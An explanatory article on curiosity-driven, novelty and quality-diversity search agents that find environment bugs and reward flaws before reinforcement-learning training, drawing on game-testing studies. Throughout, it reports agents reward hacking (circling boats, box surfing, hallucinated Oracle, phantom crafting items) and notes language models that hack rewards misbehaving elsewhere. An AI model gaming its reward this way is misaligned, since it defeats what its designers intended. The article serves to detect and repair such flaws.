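# Curiosity-driven agents that search environments and rewards for exploitable bugs

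## What is an exploitable bug, and why look for it before training?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in a simulated world, receives a score for what it does, and gradually changes its behaviour to raise that score. It will learn any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that relies on a fault in the simulation or a mistake in the scoring. Researchers have often found such faults by accident, when a trained program did something odd. Other researchers build programs to look for them on purpose. Some of these programs earn reward for reaching situations that are new to them, a design called artificial curiosity. Others collect many different ways of playing, or try to score without doing the task. The question is whether such a search can find the flaws in a simulated world before anyone trains a learning agent in it.

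### The vocabulary, in one small game

Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built several small test arenas at the games company Electronic Arts. In the simplest, an agent must get past some walls to reach a set of goals. The arena and its rules make up the *environment*. A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, how fast it is moving and where the next goal lies. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, here a game controller input such as walking, turning or jumping. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, which in this arena is a small positive number for moving towards the goal and a negative number of the same size for moving away from it.

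One attempt, from the starting position until the clock runs out, is an *episode*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

where r₁ is the reward after the first action and r_T the reward after the last. (Many algorithms give later rewards a little less weight.) The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, nowadays usually a neural network. Training means playing a very large number of episodes and adjusting the policy after each batch, so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. The agents of Bergdahl and colleagues needed between 50 million and a billion frames of play. Nothing enters this process except the return. What the designer had in mind matters only so far as the environment and the reward express it.

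### Three kinds of fault

One wall in the arena lacks a collision mesh, the invisible surface that a game engine uses to stop bodies from passing through each other, so an agent can walk through the wall. This is an *environment bug*, meaning that the simulated world does not work as its designer intended, regardless of the reward.

A *specification flaw* is a gap between the task or reward as written and what the designer meant. Suppose the arena's designer had left out the penalty for moving away from the goal. An agent that walked twenty metres to the goal would earn twenty metres' worth of reward, while one that repeatedly stepped a metre forward and a metre back would earn one metre's worth per round trip. In any episode with time for more than twenty round trips, pacing would earn more reward than reaching the goal. With the penalty, the reward for each round trip adds up to zero.

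*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of machine-learning systems that surprised their makers, 16 of them new and the rest from the public record. One of the older accounts is about CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players also score by hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI used the game's score as the reward and expected the agent to race. Without any malfunction in the game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

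The third fault is a state the agent cannot leave, or one it should be able to reach but cannot. In one version of their arena, Bergdahl and colleagues placed five areas that trapped any agent that entered. Game testers care about such traps because they can make a game unplayable.

The line between environment bugs and specification flaws is not sharp. Dharna and colleagues classify a flaw by whether the fix changes the reward or the environment, so the category can depend on which fix the researchers choose. In their StarCraft II example, agents training for small battles learned to run out of the zone in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their units and fought competently, earning the agents the reward. The researchers changed the boundary, so the collection lists the case as a weakness of the environment. If they had instead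 penalized the agents for leaving, it would have been listed under faulty rewards.

An environment bug or a specification flaw becomes an *exploit* only when using it raises the agent's return. If walking through a faulty wall earns no extra reward, training will not reinforce it, however often the agent does it. Training reinforces the use of a flaw only if the agent finds it often enough and gets a higher return from it than it can already get by other means. The result is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward through an exploit without doing what the designer intended (Skalse and colleagues defined it formally in 2022). A trap nearly always reduces reward, since the agent forfeits the rest of the episode. Training therefore teaches agents to avoid the trap, and the fault stops showing up in their behavior. Bergdahl and colleagues located their five traps by plotting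 where agents were when training episodes ended, a record that a fully trained policy would not have supplied.

### Flaws that ordinary training uncovered

In the best-known case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a physics simulator (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). The arena held movable boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. At each step the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. An episode lasted 240 steps, and for the first 40 percent the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Neither team was rewarded for touching objects.

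After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers had learned to climb in over a ramp, and by about 110 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there. The researchers expected this to be the last development. But at around 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it across the floor to the fort. They could do this because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the environment allowed this even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent standing on a box could grip it and move the box along with itself.

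That rule had been in the environment since the first episode, but it was of little use to seekers while they could use a ramp. It became useful once the hiders had taken the ramps away. A flaw can thus go unexploited for hundreds of millions of episodes until something else changes, here the opponents' play, and makes it useful.

The agents found other flaws too. Hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that forced the ramps through the wall and out of the game, where seekers could no longer reach them. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's announcement, seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves into the air. Hiders also fled the arena, carrying something to hide behind. Dharna and colleagues write that this won the hiders every game in early builds, which had no outer boundary, but Packt Hub's summary says it happened in rare cases. In the original paper, Baker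 and colleagues confirm the behaviour and give the remedy, a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square. They also trace box surfing to the movement action they had given their agents, although *AI Finds A Way* calls it a bug in the physics simulator. Pushing ramps through walls is therefore the better example of a fault in the simulated physics. OpenAI said the team had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

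An older case, not in the 2026 collection, involves a different training method and a much simpler game. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested an evolution strategy on eight Atari games. The algorithm starts from one setting of a neural network's 1.7 million parameters, makes 798 randomly altered copies, and lets each copy play an episode. It then averages the best 50, judged only by score, with most weight on the top scorers, and repeats the process from that average.

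In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies. One policy finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported no known case of a human player finding the trick. Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade machine, told the BBC that he thought the behaviour looked wrong and doubted that the arcade version would show it, which suggests an error in the Atari port.

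Another policy for the same game earned points without any malfunction, by luring an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought enough points to earn a new one, so the cycle could continue indefinitely. The same algorithm, optimizing only the score, had therefore found both an environment bug and a specification flaw. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported a similar pair from other Atari games. A loop in Krull kept yielding extra lives, which they attributed to the game's design. In Elevator Action, a character touched bullets and started to die but survived, which they suspected was a bug.

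The Q\*bert bug was also hard to trigger. The same network, started from slightly different positions, missed it in 22 of 30 evaluation games. Of the three five-hour training runs on Q\*bert, the best averaged 263,242 points, with an enormous spread. The other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. Anyone who had done only one of the weaker runs would have had no reason to suspect the bug existed.

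### What the order of events changes

In all these cases, the flaw was discovered during training, when the agent could already learn to exploit it. The learning algorithm starts reinforcing an exploit from the first episode in which the exploit earns reward, so later episodes contain more and more of it and less of anything else. By the time a person notices, the policy has been trained on the exploit for a while.

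The reward curve doesn't show whether agents are exploiting a bug. Researchers working with the StarCraft agents saw rewards rising and believed that training was going to plan, until they looked at what the agents were doing.

An exploit can also keep an agent from learning what it was supposed to learn next. Dharna and colleagues describe an OpenAI project that trained agents to play Minecraft, where players craft materials into better and better tools. A quirk of the game's recipe book let an agent make an unusable item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted the item as obtained. The agent collected the reward for a crafting table but had no real table, so it could not make the wooden pickaxe that comes next. The researchers suspected that this was the main reason training from their general model failed. When they started from a model that had seen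 more of the opening minutes of human play, the problem did not arise. In language models the damage may spread further, since there is evidence that models that learn to hack rewards go on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

Not every flaw ruins a training run. *AI Finds A Way* is a collection of surprises, so it leaves out flaws that nobody noticed or that did no harm. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a preregistered experiment on programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems. The reason to look early is that a flaw found before training can be repaired without having to train again. Baker and colleagues needed 34 hours of large-scale computing for the first 132 million episodes of hide-and-seek. At that pace, box surfing appears after about four days, and a team that wants to remove it has to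 change the environment and repeat the training. The developers of *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated online shop for testing and training AI agents, closed each exploit that their audits found and wrote a test that fails if the exploit comes back.

### Sending a searcher in first

The proposal is to send a searching agent into the environment before the *learner*, the agent the designer wants to train. The searcher looks for exploits, a step called *screening*. People or programs check what it finds, then repair the environment or the reward function so that the exploits no longer earn reward, a step called *hardening*. The searcher then searches again, and training starts once it finds no exploits that matter.

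Bergdahl and colleagues compared a learning agent with a scripted one of the kind that game studios already use, which follows a map of walkable routes. The scripted agent never found the wall without a collision mesh, because its map did not lead through walls. The learning agent had no built-in assumptions about how the game should be played, and it walked through. Their setup also produced 30,000 actions a second, by their estimate the output of 3,000 human players. But this is modest evidence for using a learning agent to find bugs. The researchers had planted the faults themselves, and the agent was rewarded for reaching goals, so it found this fault because walking through the wall was a shortcut. It wandered over the whole map early in training, but once fully trained it kept to a near-optimal path and would have missed a fault anywhere else. An agent meant to search for bugs needs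 a reward for something other than reaching goals, so that it keeps exploring.

Some developers of language models already screen their environments for exploitable bugs before training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repeated rounds of screening with *hack agents*, which try to earn reward without doing the task. Screening may not be enough, though. *Avalon-M1* (2026) also describes auditing environments in advance, but its developers still had to merge 305 fixes during the training run.

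One reason for such late discoveries may be that the agent being trained searches better than earlier agents did. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. It succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than any earlier method, without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mold, which causes hallucinations that make the game display each monster as a different, randomly chosen one. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the reward function counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit. The researchers guessed that their agent explored better because it used a language model to judge its progress. If any of the earlier agents had been used to screen the environment for bugs, it would have missed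 this one.

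## How does a curious agent decide where to look?

To keep an agent exploring, designers usually give it a *novelty bonus*, a number that the algorithm computes from what the agent has already experienced and adds to the reward from the environment:

total reward = r_env + β · r_bonus

The constant β sets the weight of the bonus. A tester who cares only about exploration can drop r_env altogether. Other methods keep an archive of places reached or strategies tried instead of giving a bonus at each step. With either approach, someone has to decide which situations count as the same. If a bug shows up only as a difference between two situations treated as the same, the agent gets no bonus or new archive entry for finding it.

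### Counting visits

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. Many researchers use 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of visits so far. At Electronic Arts, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the bonus fall in a straight line. Their agents explored a game map 500 metres on a side and received no reward except this one:

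R = R_max · (1 − N / max_counter)

Here R_max is 0.5, max_counter is 500, and N is the visit counter of the place where the agent stands.

A state in this scheme is a point in three-dimensional space. At each observation, the program compares the agent's position with a list of stored points. If the nearest one is more than 5 metres away, the program adds the position to the list with a counter of 1. Otherwise, it adds 1 to the nearest point's counter. The first visit earns a reward of 0.5 × (1 − 1/500) = 0.499, slightly below the nominal maximum of 0.5 because the counter starts at 1. The 250th visit earns 0.25, and the 500th earns nothing.

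The 500 rewards available at each point total about 125 units, and agents can use them up quickly. An episode of 3,000 steps is one minute of play, so if the counter rises at every step, one agent standing still uses up a point's reward in ten seconds. Gordillo and colleagues ran 320 agents at once. Soon the only reward left is in places the agents seldom reach.

The 5-metre threshold is a compromise. A smaller threshold means more points to store and compare, while a larger one spaces new points so far apart that the agents rarely receive a fresh reward. But 5 metres is nearly three times the height of the 1.7-metre character. A pocket behind a wall, where a player could get stuck, may lie entirely within 5 metres of a point that agents have already visited on the intended side. An agent that slips into the pocket then gets no more reward than one standing in front of the wall.

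The count also leaves out everything except position. The agents in this experiment could sense their speed, their orientation and whether they were climbing, but none of that affected the bonus. In the Minecraft quirk described earlier, the recipe book made an unusable item appear in the inventory, and a player can trigger such a fault without moving. An agent rewarded only for position has no reason to try an unusual order of inventory actions in a room it knows, since every order leaves it at the same point with the same shrinking bonus. It may still find the fault, but only by chance.

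The designer could make the inventory part of the state, but the number of states would grow fast. Gordillo and colleagues estimated that their map had about 25,000 reachable points. With 20 items that a player either has or lacks, there would be about 26 billion combinations of place and inventory. Agents would visit most of these once or never, so almost every state would look equally new. Researchers have tried to solve this with *pseudo-counts*, which come from a statistical model of the states seen so far and treat a new state as partly familiar if it resembles old ones. The designer then no longer has to decide by hand which states count as the same, but the model still has to treat some differences as small.

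### Paying for bad predictions

Neural networks tend to predict badly in situations unlike those they have trained on. Prediction error can therefore stand in for a visit count, and the program needs no list of states. The best-known version is the intrinsic curiosity module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built from three parts:

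1. An encoder φ turns each state s, which here is a few successive screen images, into a short list of numbers φ(s), called features.
2. An inverse model looks at the features before and after a step and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder learns by helping this guess succeed.
3. A forward model takes the features before the step, together with the action, and predicts the features after it.

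The bonus is the forward model's error:

r_bonus = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ̂(s′) is the prediction for the next state, φ(s′) is what the encoder actually produced, and η is a scaling constant. The forward model keeps training on the agent's experience, so a transition pays less as it becomes familiar.

Pathak and colleagues use the example of leaves moving in a breeze to explain why their agent predicts features instead of raw pixels. A model that predicted pixels would never predict the leaves' movement accurately, so the agent would keep earning reward for watching them. The leaves do not help predict the agent's action, so the encoder does not need to represent them.

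The same filter can hide bugs. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues point out that features filtered this way may omit important things that the agent cannot affect immediately. Suppose a faulty lever opens the wrong door, in another room, half a minute later. No single step links the agent's action to the door, so the features may not include the door.

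Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a simpler bonus. It uses a *target network* f, whose random settings never change, and a *predictor network* f̂, which trains to copy the target's output on the observations that the agent collects. For an observation x,

r_bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and only gives the predictor something to learn. The predictor matches it best on observations similar to those it has trained on. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on many images of a handwritten zero and a varying number of images of another digit. The more images of the other digit the predictor trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

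Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of keys, doors and traps in which hundreds of steps can separate one reward from the next. In tests on the game, the exploration bonus often jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up an object. Agents trained on the bonus alone consistently found more than half of the rooms.

The two kinds of prediction error lead the agent to different bugs. Random network distillation and visit counts both score the observation the agent reaches, regardless of how it got there. If a glitch moves the player instantly from one familiar room to another, their bonus stays close to zero. The forward model in the curiosity module would predict that the player was still in the first room, so the jump would produce a large bonus until the model learned to expect it. Random network distillation, however, can reward a strange image that the agent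 did nothing to cause. Neither method rewards a fault that doesn't affect the observation, such as an error in a hidden score.

Curious agents also struggle with plans whose rewards come late. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six locked doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. Two of the doors block the last room, so the player must leave two easier doors shut to reach it. Burda and colleagues found that the agent's bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the points lost by not using them early, and the agent only rarely stumbled on the right order. The screen shows how many keys the player holds, so letting an agent see its inventory doesn't guarantee that it will try unusual ways of using it.

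The bonus can also measure novelty unevenly. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) describes how the bonus starts at different values for states that are all new, and becomes inconsistent after long training. The paper's remedy is to copy a whole distribution of random targets and compute the bonus from that distribution's statistics. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) uses a similar method, but its analysis assumes that the targets for different states are independent, which the paper notes may not hold for similar states.

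### Noise that never becomes familiar

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong. The model may have seen too few similar examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or its training may have failed to find the best answer. Only the first indicates novelty. Randomness causes the *noisy-TV problem*, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors finds a television showing static and stays there, because no amount of experience makes the next image predictable.

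In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. They added a television and an action that changed its channel. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents still reached the reward consistently after enough training.

The same trap also appeared without a television. Experimenters often make Atari games less predictable by having the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. Burda and colleagues report in the distillation paper that an agent with a forward-model bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. The random repeats made it impossible to predict whether the agent's next step at the boundary would take it across.

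This attraction to noise can help a bug tester, since a flickering texture or a jittering object may itself be a fault. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned and began cycling through background colours at random. But a single harmless source of noise can also take up the rest of the search.

The curiosity module's filter removes noise that the agent cannot influence, but it fails when the agent holds the remote control, because its actions then change the picture. Random network distillation avoids predicting random events, since its target always gives the same output for the same image. However, each frame of static is a new image, so the noise can still earn a bonus. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) uses a model that estimates how much of the prediction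 error is irreducible. The bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of that estimate. The estimate becomes reliable only after a good deal of experience, and until then the agent may still favour the noise.

An older idea is to reward *learning progress*, meaning the fall in prediction error. Static produces large errors but no progress. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use this bonus:

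r_bonus = g(o, a) − ε(o, a)

The second term, ε, is the logarithm of the forward model's squared error after the agent has seen observation o, taken action a and seen what followed. The first term comes from a separate *error model*, g, which estimates what that error would have been before the forward model's latest update. If the update helped, the difference is positive. Hou and colleagues prove that directly comparing the old and new forward models' errors, without an error model, can give a negative difference even when the forward model has learned something.

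Researchers tested several curiosity bonuses on Mountain Car, a small simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and measured *coverage*, the share of bins the agent visited. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers.

| Bonus | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-model error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
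| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

Learning progress lost the least, but it needed a second network and explored less of the quiet environment than two of the other methods in the table. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also doubtful, because each figure averages only five runs and the reported spread for learning progress under noise is 14.6 percentage points, more than twice the lead.

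Hou and colleagues still call exploration amid noise an open problem. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that a model can be learning while its error stays level or even rises for a time. Any bonus based on falling error would then measure no progress, or negative progress, and give the agent no reason to continue.

Even with a better measure of learning progress, an agent could stop investigating a bug too soon. For example, a physics fault might throw a character in a random direction. Once the agent's model has learned to expect the throw, it can't learn to predict the direction, so the agent is no longer rewarded for returning. Someone looking for the cause of the fault might want many more examples.

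### Returning before exploring

Even without noise, an agent can lose a promising place it has found. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, collecting novelty bonuses on the way. It then wanders by chance into the east maze, finds plenty of new reward there, and explores that maze completely. Unexplored rooms remain in the west, but the agent has already used up the bonuses along the path to them. The paper calls this *detachment*.

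Forgetting makes the problem worse. A neural network that trains for a long time on new experience can lose what it learned before, so after exploring the east the agent may no longer know the way through the west. Restoring the old bonuses would not be enough, because the cycle could repeat. A large store of past experience could help in theory, but it would have to hold the relevant episodes until the agent needed them, and very large stores make training less stable.

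A third difficulty is *derailment*. Learning agents usually add some random variation to their actions, which helps them discover distant places but also makes it hard to get back to them. If a route requires 100 exact actions and an agent replaces one in twenty at random with a wrong one, it will complete the route in only about 0.6 percent of attempts (0.95^100).

Go-Explore replaces the bonus with an archive. It groups similar states into *cells* and stores one way of reaching each cell. The search starts with a single cell and repeats four steps:

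1. Choose a cell from the archive. Cells that the search has rarely visited, or that recently led to new ones, have a higher chance, but no cell's chance is ever zero.
2. Return to it without exploring on the way, by loading a saved state of the simulator or replaying the stored actions.
3. Take up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95 percent of the time so that the character actually gets somewhere.
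4. Add every new cell to the archive. If the search has reached an old cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, replace the stored route.

The exploration phase uses no neural network, so there is no learned behavior to forget. The archive prevents detachment, and exact return prevents derailment. However, exact return requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, or at least one that behaves identically on every replay. Saving states cut the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying. If the simulator can do neither, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a policy that can travel to any requested cell, which they expect to take much more computation.

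Game studios can often restore a saved state, which lets a testing agent restart from a place it has already reached. *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing* (Lu, Georgescu and Verwey, 2022) adapts Go-Explore to maps by treating each position, at a resolution of one metre, as a cell. Every 128 steps, the agents restart from a stored position s, drawn with probability proportional to 1/n(s), and then act at random. Lu and colleagues also tested these restarts with an agent trained by random network distillation, which explored faster than the random agent at first but then fell behind it. They suggest that behaviour learned early in the search may not transfer to parts of the map reached later. Gordillo and colleagues had earlier combined restarts with curiosity by restarting their count-driven agents at rarely visited points.

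When an agent keeps an archive, the definition of a cell determines which situations count as new. Ecoffet and colleagues first shrank each screen of Montezuma's Revenge to 11 by 8 pixels in a few shades of grey and treated identical shrunken screens as one cell, so an object that disappeared in the shrinking could not make a situation new. In another version, they defined a cell by the character's position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was holding, so picking up a key in a familiar room created a new cell. The average final score rose from about 44,000 in the first version to about 666,000 in the second.

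Even this richer cell does not record the order of events. A player who takes key A and then key B ends up in the same cell as one who takes B and then A. If a fault appears only after the second order, the search may trigger it, but nothing ensures that the archive keeps it. The archive might delete the evidence, since it keeps only one route per cell. It would keep a shortcut through a wall because the route is shorter, but discard a longer route that passed through a faulty wall to reach the same place. A tester therefore needs to log the discarded routes as well.

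### Comparing whole strategies

*Novelty search* scores an entire strategy by how much it differs from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011) developed it in *Abandoning Objectives* for problems where the obvious measure of progress leads to a dead end. Their example is a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push both fingers further in, which looks like a step backwards. An algorithm that rewards only visible progress will reject that step. In their maze experiment, novelty search ignored the goal but reached it in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded getting closer.

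After each trial, the program summarises the policy's behaviour in a few numbers, b. It compares them with an archive A of earlier summaries. The version in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Conti, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), averages the distances to the k most similar entries:

novelty(b, A) = (1/k) · (‖b − b₁‖ + … + ‖b − b_k‖)

Suppose b is the point where the character ends up, earlier runs ended at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and k is 2. A run that ends at (3, 4) is 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3.5. One that ends at (0, 1) scores only 2. The algorithm then alters the policy to raise the expected novelty. As the archive fills, behaviour that used to score well scores lower.

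Conti and colleagues measured the novelty of a simulated humanoid's behavior by its final position. Although the search ignored the task's reward, the humanoid consistently learned to walk, because falling over in new ways soon stops producing new end points. But this measure ignores what happens along the way, so a character that passes through a wall, duplicates an item and walks back to an old end point would not count as doing anything new. If the measure used only horizontal coordinates, it would also miss a character that fell straight through the floor.

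Choosing a better summary takes knowledge of the environment that a tester may lack. In *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms*, Paolo (2022) trained a network to produce the summary from observations. The first version still required knowing when to take the observation, so he then studied ways of encoding the whole sequence of observations.

Ignoring reward causes a different kind of miss, because pure novelty search does not practise what it finds. An exploit yields more reward as the agent gets better at it, but novelty search may try it once, record the behaviour and move on. Conti and colleagues therefore tried averaging novelty with reward, after converting both to ranks so that neither dominated. In another variant, the weight on reward starts at its maximum, falls while the score is stuck and rises again when the score improves. Paolo kept the two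 searches separate. Novelty search explores, and whenever it finds a reward, a second algorithm tries to increase that reward locally. All these methods use some of their trials to improve known behaviour instead of finding new behaviour.

### Keeping the best strategy of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* builds the mixture into its goal. In the notation of Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, each candidate x has a score f(x) and a behaviour b(x), and the search looks for the best candidate for every behaviour b:

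x*(b) = the x with the highest f(x) among those with b(x) = b

The most widely used algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few features of interest, then divides the range of each feature into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm tries some random candidates and places each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes a slightly altered copy of its candidate, runs the copy, and measures the copy's score and features. The copy takes over the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a candidate with a lower score.

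This kind of grid could help testers find specification flaws. In the boat race described earlier, an agent scored well by circling in a lagoon. A tester might use laps completed and targets hit as the grid's two features, and the game's points as the score. The circling boat would then occupy the cell for no laps and many targets, where its high score would look odd beside the scores of boats that finished. An ordinary search for the highest score would return only the top-scoring boat, with no others to compare it to.

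A candidate counts as new if it has a combination of features that no earlier candidate has shown. Candidates with the same combination share a cell, and the algorithm keeps only the one with the highest score. For example, if two boats complete no laps and hit many targets, one by circling and the other by driving through a wall, the algorithm discards the lower-scoring boat. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may be empty because the combination is impossible or because the search failed to find it.

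More features would separate more exploits, but the grid grows quickly. With ten intervals per feature, two features give 100 cells and eight give 100 million. Each attempt to fill a cell requires another simulation run, and in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) identify the large number of these evaluations as the method's main drawback. One alternative divides the space of behaviours into a chosen number of irregular regions. Another, which Mazouni and colleagues describe, has no fixed cells and admits a candidate if its behaviour is far enough from those already stored. The designer must still choose the features, and two faults with similar values for those features will still compete for one place.

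## What have curious agents found in game worlds?

Video games are well suited to trying out curious agents as testers because many of their faults are easy to see and studios already employ people to look for them. Some researchers judge the agents by how many bugs they find, while others measure only coverage, the share of places or situations the agents visit. They rely on coverage because they assume that an agent that explores more of a game is more likely to run into its anomalies. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly in *Towards Agent-Based Testing of 3D Games using Reinforcement Learning*.

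Bug counts also need care, because researchers often plant bugs in a level before the test. In *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022), a game practitioner objects to this practice: "You don't want to find the bugs you already know about". Planting bugs does let researchers tell how many the agents missed. But people plant the kinds of bug they can think of, so finding a bug that nobody knew about is better evidence that the search is worth running.

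### A map half a kilometre wide

The most detailed account of game testing by curious agents comes from Gordillo and colleagues at Electronic Arts, who built a 500-metre map. The map rises 50 metres, and players get around it by chaining jumps, climbing certain walls and riding elevators. Each of the 320 agents sensed its surroundings through 12 rays, which measured the distance to the nearest surface and identified the kind of object. One version of the agents also received a small camera image. All the agents shared a single policy, and their only reward was the bonus for rarely visited places.

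To test whether learning mattered, the researchers also ran agents that acted at random but, like the curious agents, restarted from rarely visited points. They ran each version five times. The random agents covered the easily accessible places and then stalled. They never found the bridge into one of the areas, and extra time did not get them through the harder climbs. The curious agents took about 24 hours to cover 90 percent of the roughly 25,000 points that the researchers thought a player could reach, and using the camera image improved their coverage.

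An earlier experiment by the same group suggests why random movement fails on such a map. Bergdahl and colleagues placed a goal in an arena with moving platforms, where agents could reach it only by jumping onto two thin ledges. Their agents reached it only at the end of training. An agent that had not learned to jump accurately would almost never have reached a bug beyond those ledges.

### From visited points to bugs

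Gordillo and colleagues built several tools for reading the agents' records because a list of visited points does not show which ones should be unreachable for players. Each tool exposed at least one fault.

Before training, the designer can draw an *exploration boundary* around the part of the map that the agents should explore. An episode ends when an agent crosses it. Storing every agent's path would take too much space, so the system saves a path only if it crosses the boundary well away from earlier crossings. When the researchers drew the boundary along the outer walls, the saved paths revealed several ways out of the map. One went through a wall segment whose collision box the researchers had deliberately removed. They did not expect another, which appeared on an early version of the map. Agents got stuck in a gap between two objects, and the physics engine eventually threw them into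 the sky and out of bounds. The researchers closed the gap, but the engine presumably still tended to throw stuck characters upwards.

Designers can mark *regions of interest* inside the boundary, and the system saves paths into these in the same way. The researchers marked two places that players were not supposed to reach. The agents found a way into one but not the other, and the saved path showed the designers where to look.

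The *connectivity graph* links two visited points if an agent has travelled from one to the other. The links have a direction, since a character can drop off a ledge that it cannot climb. A designer picks any two points, and the software plans a route between them from what the agents have done. For one platform that players were supposed to reach by elevator, the route went straight up the wall, because the slope at one corner was unintentionally shallow enough to climb. After the researchers changed the slope, the elevator was the only way up.

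The last tool looks for traps by counting how many episodes ended at each point and picking out *outliers*, where far more episodes ended than elsewhere. The researchers had planted several surfaces that froze any character touching them, and the tool found them all. It also found another fault they had not planted, a gap between two platforms that agents fell into and could not escape. But the researchers' examples also include a region designed to trap anyone who fell in. The tool does not distinguish intended traps from unintended ones, so a person has to sort them.

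The researchers describe in detail three faults that the agents found and nobody had planted: the gap that launched agents skyward, the climbable slope and the trap between platforms. All three are environment bugs that affect where a character can go. The agents received no score from the game, so this experiment could not have revealed a flaw in a reward function.

The experiment also did not show that the extra coverage led to the discovery of the bugs. The researchers compared the curious and random agents only by coverage. Random agents can fall into gaps too, and they might have found the faulty ones without any training if those gaps were easy to reach.

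### Bugs in games made for players

Gordillo and colleagues built their own map for the test. Two years earlier, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Wuji*, had tried a related method on commercial games. They began with the bugs, analysing 1,349 real ones from four commercial products. From these they derived four *test oracles*, checks that decide whether an observed event is a bug. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) gives short definitions of them:

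- Crash: the game stops working.
- Stuck: the agent can no longer win.
- Game balance: the game is too easy or too hard.
- Logical: the game enters an invalid state.

Wuji, the testing program, combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm to optimise for both winning and exploring. Zheng and colleagues explain that some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult tasks. An agent that explores without playing well may never get that far, and one that only tries to win has little incentive to leave a route that works. Optimising for both should produce agents that make progress while still trying unusual things.

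The researchers tested Wuji on a simple maze game and two commercial combat games. In the commercial games, which other people had made and tested, it found three previously unknown bugs that the games' developers confirmed. However, *Agents in the Sandbox* (2025), which presents a tool for reproducing crashes in Minecraft, describes Wuji as limited to predefined game areas and a narrow set of actions.

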